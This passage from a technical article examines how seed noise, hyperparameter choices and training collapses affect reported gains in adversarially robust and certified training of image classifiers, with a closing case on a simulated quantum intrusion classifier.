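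Early stopping did not fully explain why older and newer methods scored differently. TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on an image and on its attacked copy, already stopped early, as its code cut the learning rate at the 75th pass through the data and ended training at the 76th. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) also noticed that Rice and colleagues' plain networks, even without early stopping, were much more robust than those in the 2018 paper that introduced PGD training. They suspected that routine training settings caused the difference.

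A comparison of 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10 found that their settings varied. Training lasted from 30 to 300 passes through the training data, and the batch size, the number of images per training step, ranged from 32 to 256. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, was 0.0001 in four papers, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

Weight decay mattered most. Pang and colleagues trained a wide 34-layer network with each of the three values, keeping all other settings the same.

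| Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Across the three settings, robust accuracy under PGD rose by more than 7 points while clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3, so the settings would have looked equivalent on clean accuracy alone. Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the networks' decision boundaries and found that the higher weight decay left wider margins around the images. Weight decay shifts these margins in the same direction each time, whereas any shift from changing the seed is due to chance.

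The TRADES code and Rice and colleagues used different settings for weight decay, the random starting point of the training attack and the batch normalisation mode during the attack. Together these differences could change robust accuracy by about 5 points. Weight decay probably accounts for most of this, because raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 4.5 points under PGD, while changing the batch normalisation mode lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

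Some settings had smaller effects. The next table gives results for ResNet-18, which reached 53.58% under PGD and 48.51% under AutoAttack with the default settings.

| Change from the default | 10-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate rises gradually over the first 10 to 20 passes | 53.29 to 53.43 | 48.12 to 48.37 |
| Moderate label smoothing (0.3) | 54.34 | 49.24 |
| Training attacks end early on some images | 52.65 to 53.22 | 45.96 to 46.60 |
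| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | 50.69 | not reported |
| Batches of 512, with a learning rate four times as high | 53.36 | not reported |
| Adam optimiser instead of gradient descent with momentum | 48.87 | 44.04 |

The gradual start made no difference detectable in single runs. Larger batches lowered accuracy by nearly 3 points at the old learning rate, but by only 0.2 once the learning rate was raised in proportion, so changing the batch size alone would make it look responsible for a drop that came mostly from the unadjusted learning rate. Ending some training attacks early lowered accuracy by less than a point under PGD but by about 2 points or more under AutoAttack, so testing only with PGD, the weaker attack, would have missed most of the drop.

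Like ADR, label smoothing softens the targets, but it spreads the removed probability evenly over all classes and uses no second network. It gained 0.7 points under AutoAttack on the same architecture, compared with ADR's 1.57. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from single runs in different papers, but it suggests that part of ADR's gain could come from softer targets of any kind, and only the rest from better-informed targets. Five reruns of ADR against label smoothing could separate these contributions, which five reruns against hard labels cannot do.

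### Tuned defences and untuned baselines

Researchers who propose a defence usually try several settings for it, but they often take the baseline's score from an earlier paper or run its published code unchanged. The measured gain then comes from both the defence and better settings, but all of it is attributed to the defence. The gain will recur with new seeds because every run uses the better settings.

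Pang and colleagues' retraining of TRADES lets us quantify this. The table gives AutoAttack results for the wide 34-layer network, with the other settings held constant.

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 |

With equal weight decay, TRADES beat the baseline by 2.2 points at the lower value and 1.6 at the higher. A paper that used the higher value only for TRADES would have reported a gain of 5.1 points, and one that used it only for the baseline would have reported a loss of 1.3. All four differences are several times as large as the seed noise in ResNet-18. If seed noise is similarly small in wide networks, runs with more seeds would reproduce whichever difference the researchers had measured.

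These results also qualify the earlier finding that plain adversarial training matches TRADES. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 for the plain method and compared it with TRADES as published, which used 0.0002. With equal settings, TRADES appears to have a real advantage in robustness, although its clean accuracy is about 2 points lower. Poor settings can therefore make a useful defence look ineffective, as well as make a useless one look effective.

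The length of training can have the same effect. In Addepalli and colleagues' main ResNet-18 comparison, DAJAT reached 51.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after 110 epochs. The method it builds on, a variant of TRADES, reached 49.67% with weight averaging after 110 epochs and 51.45% after 200. Training the baseline for longer cut DAJAT's lead from 1.8 points to 0.03, although the original lead was about 25 times the standard deviation they measured between runs.

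DAJAT's clean accuracy was still 4 points higher than that of the longer-trained baseline, which also needed nearly twice as much computing time. With 200 passes and stronger training attacks, DAJAT reached a robust accuracy of 52.50%, about a point above the baseline. The evidence suggests that DAJAT trains robust networks with less computing time and better clean accuracy, but that its advantage in robustness is smaller than the first comparison suggests.

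Addepalli and colleagues also found that applying weight decay to the batch normalisation layers, a setting few readers would think to check, greatly reduced robust accuracy. In networks trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, robust accuracy was 49.18% when weight decay applied only to the other weights and 36.36% when it applied to all of them. Two research groups could therefore both describe their method as "adversarial training with CutMix and weight decay" and report results almost 13 points apart.

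ADR's advantage shrinks as the baseline improves. Wu and colleagues combined it with two general techniques, one that averages the weights over training and one that makes the network less sensitive to small weight changes. Adding ADR to both raised robust accuracy by 0.46 points for ResNet-18 and 0.25 for a wide 34-layer network. With TRADES as the base method, adding ADR to both techniques lowered robust accuracy by 0.66 points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement becomes indistinguishable on datasets with few classes when all the techniques are used. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ADR still added about a point.

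### Reading a gain of half a point

Suppose researchers fix a bug in the code that augments their training images, and robust accuracy rises by 0.48 points, from 51.40% in one run before the fix to 51.88% in one run after it.

A single run on each side gives no estimate of the noise, so the estimate has to come from similar experiments. With a between-run standard deviation of 0.20 points, as in Wu and colleagues' plain runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.20, or 0.28 points. The gain is 1.7 times that, and chance would produce a difference at least as large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. With a between-run standard deviation of 0.07, as for DAJAT, the gain would be almost five times the standard deviation of the difference. The conclusion therefore depends on which experiment supplies the estimate, and 0.20 is the safer choice because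 it rests on more runs.

Five runs on each side would probably show whether the gain is due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of the difference would be 0.13 points. If the gain stayed at 0.48 points, its t value would be 3.8.

The reader would then need to ask what else changed between the two versions of the code. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added about 3.5 points under AutoAttack. If the effect is roughly proportional over that range, a rise from 0.00020 to 0.00024 would produce the whole 0.48 points. The repair is a convincing cause only if the two versions share all their other settings, train for the same number of passes over the data and choose their checkpoints in the same way.

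### Gaps on the RobustBench leaderboard

These experiments come from an earlier stage of the field. On RobustBench, the network of Rice and colleagues scores 53.42% and the original TRADES network scores 53.08%, ranking 62nd and 64th among the 75 defended CIFAR-10 networks in the public collection. The top two networks in the 2021 edition, at 66.56% and 65.87%, now rank 11th and 13th. Croce and colleagues list three networks from 2024 at the top, with 73.71%, 73.10% and 71.59%, and no later CIFAR-10 entries.

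Each entry is one network with one score and no measure of spread. Seed noise of 0.20 points per run would give noise of 0.28 points in the difference between two networks trained once each. The median gap between neighbouring entries is slightly smaller, at 0.25 points, and only 18 of the 74 gaps are more than twice the 0.28 figure. In the most crowded part of the table, from 37th to 56th place, 20 networks lie within 2 points of one another, and retraining them all could easily change their order. The top network leads by 0.61 points, a little over twice the noise in a difference, but the noise estimate comes from a much smaller network and may not apply.

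The larger gaps in the table often reflect network size and training data as well as training methods. One 2023 method appears twice, at 70.69% with a 70-layer network and at 67.31% with a narrower 28-layer one. A 2021 method scored 66.56% with extra photographs and 64.20% with computer-generated images, using the same architecture. If a new defence scores 3 points above an older one, the whole difference may come from a bigger network or more training data. In that case, rerunning both entries would reproduce the difference.

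## Ten verified networks that differ only in their seed

In the CIFAR-10 reruns, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 points or less. Le and Cao scored networks by certified robustness and found standard deviations of up to 28.9 points, and they concluded that many published gains in certified robustness are unconvincing. But they trained their networks in the ordinary way, with no defence. Other researchers who repeated the kind of training behind those gains measured standard deviations below 1 point.

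### The experiment

Le and Cao used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and a set of images of the surface of Mars from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. For the Mars images, the network has to detect whether an image contains frost. They converted these images to the MNIST format of 28 by 28 grey pixels. For each dataset they trained ten small four-layer networks with different seeds, and stopped training each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars frost.

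They then ran a verifier called α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. A verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs for every input within ε of the original, and certifies the image if those bounds guarantee that the same class always scores highest. If the bounds are too loose to prove this, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one, continuing until it has a proof, finds an adversarial example or runs out of time.

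| Images | ε | Average certified robustness (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Correlation between two halves of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
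| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars frost, but certified robustness differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst networks. At ε = 0.007 its standard deviation was 28.9, the same as for numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, so the training recipe is almost no help in predicting an individual network's score.

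The limited number of test images explains little of the spread on MNIST. With 100 images, the binomial standard error is at most 5 percentage points. On Mars frost, the limited number of images could explain much of the spread for most values of ε.

Clean accuracy varied less than certified robustness partly because training stopped at the same accuracy for every network. The networks may therefore have trained for different numbers of passes through the data. Some of the spread in certified robustness could come from this difference in training length, which the seed influenced only indirectly.

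### A small shift on a steep curve

The MNIST average fell by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in ε. By the distance formula, a standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of about 0.001 in a network's distances to the decision boundary. That shift is a quarter of one grey level if pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, but it is about a seventh of the typical distance, so the networks did differ substantially. On Mars frost, the average fell by 5 to 9 points for each 0.0001 increase in ε, and a shift of about 0.0001 would produce most of the spread.

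Le and Cao deliberately chose values of ε over which the average falls from high to low, where the curve is steep. Nearly all the networks would pass on nearly all the images at a much smaller ε, and nearly all would fail at a much larger one. The standard deviation would be close to zero in both cases, so 28.9 points is the spread among these networks at one ε, not a general figure for seed noise.

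Some of the spread may also come from the verifier. An image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, and Le and Cao do not report how often that happened. Two equally robust networks could therefore score differently because one is easier to verify. Robust networks can be very hard to verify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained an MNIST network adversarially and measured a robust accuracy of 93.8% at ε = 0.3, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, applied a more precise verifier to another group's published CIFAR-10 network and measured a certified robustness of 58.2%, up from 54.0% in the original paper. The published network did not exactly match the one described in that paper, but the more precise verifier probably explains most of the difference.

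### The comparison with 11 published gains

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness and reported that none gave confidence intervals. The papers' largest gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, with a median of 5, so all were smaller than the highest standard deviation on either dataset.

They also used a chi-square test to check whether the true standard deviation exceeds the largest gains. For MNIST it clearly does, with a p-value below one in a trillion. For Mars frost the p-value was 0.17 against the largest gain and 0.046 against the second largest, which was 8.5 points. This test used the highest of six standard deviations, 11.8 points. The other five were between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 gains were larger than all of them. Multiplying 0.046 by six to allow for this choice gives 0.27. That correction is too severe, because the same ten networks produced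 all six standard deviations, but even a mild one would raise the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

A gain smaller than the standard deviation of single runs can still be convincing. The relevant measure is the standard error of the difference, which is √(2/n) times the standard deviation with n runs per method. For a standard deviation of 11.8 points, the standard error is 16.7 points with one run per method and 5.3 with ten. Comparing a gain with the standard deviation is therefore too lenient for papers that trained each method once, provided their noise was that large.

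It probably wasn't, because the 11 papers propose methods designed to make networks certifiable. Many such methods use certified training, which builds a verifier's calculation into training. At each step the software computes an upper limit on the loss within ε and adjusts the weights to lower it. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. Mao and colleagues give the example of a network that computes 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the maximum lies between 0 and 2. The output therefore also lies between 0 and 2, which proves that it is never negative.

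Certified training makes the curve much flatter. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a large MNIST network that had a certified error of 4.2% at ε = 0.2 and 7.0% at ε = 0.3. Its certified robustness therefore fell by about 0.03 percentage points for each 0.001 increase in ε, compared with about 30 points in Le and Cao's experiment, so a shift of 0.001 in the network's distances would be undetectable.

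### Certified training repeated over seeds

Mao and colleagues provide the broadest set of reruns. They trained networks with six certified-training methods, three times each, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Three runs are too few to estimate one method's noise well, so the last column of the table gives the square root of the average variance across the six methods.

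| Images and ε | Average certified robustness of the six methods (%) | Standard deviations between runs (points) | Combined standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.2 to 98.5 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.6 to 93.9 | 0.05 to 0.21 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.3 to 64.0 | 0.09 to 0.68 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.5 to 35.3 | 0.18 to 0.62 | 0.35 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.9 to 27.5 | 0.19 to 0.42 | 0.26 |

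Smaller experiments gave similar results. De Palma and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, repeated one of their CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 8/255 three more times. Certified robustness averaged 35.06%, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points and a range of 34.73% to 35.34%. Zhang and colleagues trained ten small MNIST architectures five times each at four values of ε, and found standard deviations between 0.008 and 0.9 points. Le and Cao marked Zhang and colleagues' paper as one of the 11 that give no interval, but its appendix reports these means and standard deviations.

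Certified training is not always this steady. Zhang and colleagues warn that plain IBP can vary widely between initialisations. IBP's bounds are very loose on an untrained network, so the early training steps have little useful signal, and some runs settle on poor weights. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses tighter bounds early in training to avoid this. Mao and colleagues used an improved version of IBP in their reruns, but plain IBP still had the largest standard deviation, 0.68 points on CIFAR-10.

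With the combined standard deviation of 0.42 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The smallest gain in the survey, 2.04 points, is more than three times that. This comparison doesn't confirm each gain, because the gains come from various datasets and methods, but it removes the main reason for doubting them all. Le and Cao recorded only the largest gain in each paper, so smaller gains in the same papers may still be due to chance.

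Seed noise of this size can change how methods rank on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Five of the six methods averaged between 34.89% and 35.32% over three runs, and the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 0.3 points, so three runs are too few to rank the five. One of them, STAPS, came last of the five with 35.11% in the main comparison by Mao and colleagues, which gives one score per method, but came first when scores were averaged over three seeds.

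Results for randomised smoothing, which some of the surveyed papers use, are similar. The technique classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A clear majority guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation up to a certain size (the certified radius) would change the result. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports five runs each of several methods. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the average radius was between 0.5% and 4% of its value. SmoothAdv averaged 0.701 and plain training with noise averaged 0.541, a gap about nine times the standard deviation of a difference between single runs. Consistency averaged 0.717, but its lead over SmoothAdv is only about one such standard deviation. If these averages are correct, comparing single runs would rank the two wrongly about one time in seven.

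Tuning changed the scores more than the seed did, as in adversarial training. Mao and colleagues tuned IBP and raised its certified robustness on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 from the published 52.85% to 55.99%, a gain of about seven times the combined standard deviation. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published lead of a newer method, MTL-IBP, over IBP shrank from 0.52 points to 0.10 points once they had tuned both.

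Le and Cao's finding still matters for networks with ordinary training, because a verification result for one such network is weak evidence about a retrained copy. These networks are also unreliable baselines. If researchers compare a certifiable network with one ordinary network at an ε where the ordinary network's curve is steep, most of the noise in the difference comes from the baseline, and repeating only the certifiable network's runs will not reduce that noise.

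### Choosing the best seed

If some seeds produce much more robust networks, a developer could train ten and keep the best. To test whether a network's advantage carries over to new images, Le and Cao counted how many of the first 50 images and how many of the other 50 the verifier certified for each network. The two counts were almost perfectly correlated on MNIST, but on Mars frost the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Jordan's comparable correlation for ordinary accuracy was 0.03.

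Le and Cao conclude from the Mars frost results that a lucky seed may not keep its advantage on other images. But a low correlation can also mean that 50 images are too few to measure the advantage. If r is the correlation between the halves, and test-set errors in the two halves are independent and equally large, the run effect makes up about 2r/(1 + r) of the variance in the full 100-image score. For the lowest Mars frost correlation, 0.31, this share is 47%, which implies a run effect with a standard deviation of about 4 points. With 1,000 images in each half, the correlation for the same networks should be about 0.9. These estimates are very uncertain because, with only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from −0.4 to 0.8. For MNIST, the run effect's share of the variance is at least 98%.

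On Mars frost at ε = 0.0006, the best of ten networks would typically score 1.5 standard deviations, or 9 points, above the average on the images used to choose it. On 100 new images, its expected advantage would be about 4 points, because the rest arose from how well the network happened to suit the first set. On MNIST, nearly all the advantage would remain on new images.

Le and Cao call this kind of selection unsound because it treats the seed as a setting to tune after testing. As with checkpoints, someone who needs one robust network can avoid the problem by reporting its score on images that weren't used to select it. The proofs apply to that network, so it doesn't matter that other seeds would have done worse.

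Using separate test images does not by itself make a comparison of methods fair. If researchers reported the best of ten networks for a defence with no effect but trained the baseline only once, the defence would still appear about 4 points better on new Mars frost images. For a fair comparison, they would need to select the baseline in the same way.

Researchers in certified training often use test images for selection, though they usually select settings and not seeds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, measured the effect of this practice by running automated searches of 300 trials per method, first with the test images and then with a validation set made from 20% of the training images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the settings chosen on the validation set gave worse combinations of clean accuracy and certified robustness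 than those chosen on the test images, for every method. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images, if the validation images were also left out of the final training. The searches may also have favoured lucky runs along with good settings.

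## Training runs that collapse: single-step adversarial training and a noisy quantum classifier

In the reruns of multi-step adversarial training and certified training, scores clustered around a single average. Some training methods that need less computation produce two clusters. A typical run might reach a robust accuracy near 50% while an unlucky one falls to nearly zero, so hardly any run scores near the average. Such collapses are most common in single-step adversarial training. Results from a simulated quantum classifier show how a couple of collapsed runs can decide a comparison between two methods.

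### One attack step instead of many

Multi-step adversarial training is slow because every attack step needs another pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, replaces PGD's many small steps with a single step as large as the budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ).

Here ∇ₓℓ is the gradient, which lists how strongly the loss depends on each colour value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1.

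Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training as ineffective, because the resulting networks resisted FGSM but not PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made it work by starting the step from a random point within the budget. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and averaged the results over three seeds per setting.

| Attack used in training | Robust accuracy under PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
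|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, step of 8/255 | 0.00 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8/255 | 44.01 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 46.06 | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 50.69 | 69 |

Wong and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the failure in the first and fourth rows. The network first becomes fairly robust, then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. Unlike in robust overfitting, accuracy drops even on the training images.

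Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM finds the most harmful perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear within the budget, so that the gradient points the same way everywhere near the image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point, which is 1 if the loss is exactly linear. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. Training can lower the loss on attacked images either by moving the decision boundary away from them or by making the loss more curved, so that a single step misses the harmful perturbations. After the collapse, the training attack is nearly harmless,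 and the network learns almost nothing about resisting stronger attacks.

The collapse does not require an over-parameterised network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter caused most of it, and when they set that filter to zero, the cosine recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

The collapse can take less than a fifth of one pass through the data. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved copies of a network every 25 training steps and found that robustness vanished within 75 steps. In another run, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% over 100 steps, while accuracy on unattacked images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of earlier weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%,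 but robustness fell by about 70%. Monitoring only the training loss and accuracy on unattacked images would therefore miss the collapse.

### A large gain with a disputed explanation

The random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%, a gain far too large to be due to chance. Wong and colleagues' explanation for the gain has held up less well. They suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied, because plain FGSM changes every colour value by exactly ε, whereas a random start also produces smaller changes.

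Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting multi-step training to perturbations that change every value by exactly ε. Over five seeds, robust accuracy averaged 50.64%, compared with 50.48% without the restriction, so the lack of variety did not reduce robustness. They proposed instead that the random start helps by making perturbations smaller. After clipping to the budget, the typical change is about 7/255 instead of 8/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With early stopping and five seeds for each method, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start averaged 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

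A later method, N-FGSM, makes this explanation look incomplete too. It adds more noise than the random start does and, as *SORA* (2026) describes, skips the clipping step, so its perturbations are typically larger than those of plain FGSM. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) measured its robust accuracy at 47.77% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of only 0.41 points over three seeds, although by this explanation it should collapse more easily than plain FGSM.

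Researchers are still proposing explanations for the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to the loss of features that several classes share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. Researchers can establish by experiment that a random start prevents collapse at ε = 8/255, but they cannot predict where it will stop working without knowing the mechanism. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, the random start worked up to 9/255 and failed at 10/255.

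### Settings in which the seed decides

Every run has the same outcome far from such a limit. At ε = 8/255, all five of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plain FGSM networks ended with a robust accuracy of 0.1% or less, while the five trained with a random start averaged 45.10%, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points. At 16/255, all five random-start networks also fell to zero.

Near the limit, some seeds collapse and others do not. Two-step PGD training at 16/255 averaged 9.92% accuracy over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 14.00 points. Accuracy cannot be negative, so with a standard deviation larger than the average, the scores cannot form a bell curve around 10%. Three runs at zero, one near 20% and one near 30% would produce these figures. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same mixture of successful and collapsed runs when their own remedy, a penalty on misaligned gradients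 called GradAlign, was too weak.

A single run in such a setting can easily mislead. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, plain FGSM reached 20.6% and FGSM with a random start only 0.1%, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained each network once because repeating the runs would have taken too much compute. The random start may do harm on ImageNet, or that run may have been unlucky.

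Runs do not always split cleanly into those that collapse and those that succeed. Wong and colleagues trained an older version of random-start FGSM on MNIST with ten seeds and measured an average robust accuracy of 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points. Their own version averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If four of the older method's runs had reached 86% and the other six 0%, the average would have been about the same, but the standard deviation would have been at least 42 points, so some runs must have ended in between.

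### Why the average misleads

Pan reports individual runs, which fall into two groups. A new single-step method collapsed on two of the four seeds used to train it on CIFAR-10. The two networks that trained successfully averaged 50.67% under AutoAttack, and the collapsed ones scored 7.57% and 7.48%. The overall average is 29.1%, more than 20 points from any of the four scores, and the standard deviation is 24.9. The average and standard deviation don't show how robust a successful network is or how often training succeeds.

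With three runs, the average also depends heavily on how many collapses happen to occur. Suppose a method collapses to 0% on one run in five and otherwise reaches about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Over many runs it would average 40%. Three runs give one of these results:

| Collapses in three runs | Probability | Average (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 50.0 | about 0.2 |
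| 1 | 38% | 33.3 | 28.9 |
| 2 | 10% | 16.7 | 28.9 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of these averages is close to 40%. About half the time, the method appears perfectly stable. If researchers ran it and an equally unreliable method three times each, there would be a 50% chance that only one of the two methods showed any collapses.

A t-test does not solve the problem, because a single extreme score raises both the difference between the averages and the standard error of that difference. If the baseline collapses in one of three runs, losing 50 points, and the defence never collapses, the averages differ by 16.7 points. The standard error is also 16.7 points, so the t value is 1.0. It would still be about 1.0 if the collapse lowered the score by only 20 points, or if one run in ten had collapsed.

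Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by listing every score, or by reporting how many runs collapsed and how well the others did. When they give only a mean and a standard deviation, a reader can sometimes work out how the runs split. Pan and Yao compared 21 training methods on CIFAR-10 with three seeds each. Under AutoAttack, 17 of them had standard deviations below 1 point, but ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27. If two of ELLE's runs scored about the same, they must have reached about 47% and the third about 3%, because the opposite split would put one run at 62%, far above every other method in the comparison.

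By the same calculation, ELLE's third network scored about 47% under 10-step PGD and 37% under 50-step PGD, so the collapse barely showed under the weaker attack. Pan and Yao choose checkpoints by accuracy under 10-step PGD on validation images, so they can end up selecting a network like this.

A small standard deviation can also hide collapses. Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% in the same comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points. But when Pan retrained it with three seeds under the same rules, every run collapsed between the 19th and 21st passes. The benchmark uses the best checkpoint of a running average of the weights, and this average loses its robustness later or not at all. The 0.30 points therefore describe how consistently this procedure gets a usable model from a failed run, rather than how often training succeeds.

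### What zero collapses can rule out

If each run collapses with probability q, the chance of seeing no collapse in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the collapse rate.

| Runs without a collapse | Collapse rates still compatible with the result |
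|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 4 | up to 53% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 7 | up to 35% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

Pan applied this bound to a proposed remedy, which checks robust accuracy on validation images after each pass through the data. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value so far, the software replaces the weights with their running average. With this remedy, the four CIFAR-10 runs scored between 50.19% and 50.61%, and none collapsed. Pan acknowledges that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%, which is no better than the two in four without the remedy.

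The comparison is weaker still because the guard reset the weights in only one of the four guarded runs. Another guarded run used a seed on which the unguarded method had collapsed, but it survived without a reset, so the guard did not prevent a collapse. Pan notes that just adding measurements during training changes the sequence of random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse.

A different experiment gives much better evidence that the resets work. Pan trained two networks that were identical for the first 18 passes and differed only in the threshold. With a threshold of 8 points, the guard reset the weights at the first sign of trouble, and the network finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one pass later, after the running average had deteriorated, and the network finished at 7.94%. Because the two runs shared their first 18 passes, luck in that earlier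 training cannot explain the difference. The experiment shows that an early enough reset can prevent a collapse, but not how often the guard will reset the weights early enough.

### A quantum classifier for network intrusions

Collapses also occur in models very different from image classifiers. Filardo (2026), in *Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation*, simulated a four-qubit quantum circuit that labels network connections as normal or as attacks. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and measuring it returns one or the other with probabilities that depend on its state. Four numbers summarise each connection, and the circuit encodes them as rotations of the qubits. It also applies rotations whose angles are adjusted during training, and links the qubits in a ring so that their states become correlated. The software then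 compares the average measurement with a threshold to choose a label.

The defence is depolarising noise of strength γ, which disturbs every qubit at random after each of the circuit's three layers. There is no noise when γ = 0. Filardo's simulation calculates the average effect of the noise exactly, so a trained classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. The main experiments use NSL-KDD, a standard collection of labelled connection records. For the robustness tests, Filardo used 490 records for training and 210 for testing.

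In preliminary work with one seed, depolarising noise appeared to affect overfitting differently from a quantum version of dropout, which randomly skips some of the trained rotations during training. Filardo repeated the comparison with 30 seeds at three training-set sizes and measured the train-test gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The table gives averages and standard deviations in percentage points.

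| Training records | No noise | Depolarising noise | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.7 ± 3.0 | 7.2 ± 2.6 | 7.0 ± 3.4 |
| 80 | 4.9 ± 2.8 | 3.9 ± 2.8 | 4.1 ± 3.0 |
| 160 | 1.9 ± 1.8 | 1.6 ± 1.8 | 1.3 ± 3.4 |
| All sizes | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Each kind of noise cut the gap by about 1 point, and their effects differed by 0.1 points (p = 0.74). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 points either side of that difference, so the experiment rules out a large difference between the two.

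A single seed could not have shown these results. With a standard deviation of 3 points per run, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. If the two kinds of noise were compared with one run each, either would come out ahead about half the time. Even the real benefit of 1 point would appear as a loss about 41% of the time.

Filardo's p-values for the benefit itself are below 0.0001 for depolarising noise and 0.004 for dropout. Filardo counts 30 seeds at three training-set sizes as 90 separate comparisons, which overstates the evidence if runs with the same seed resemble each other across sizes. But the benefit is also significant across the 30 seeds at 40 training records alone, where the p-values are 0.001 and 0.013 respectively.

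### Two collapses in seven runs
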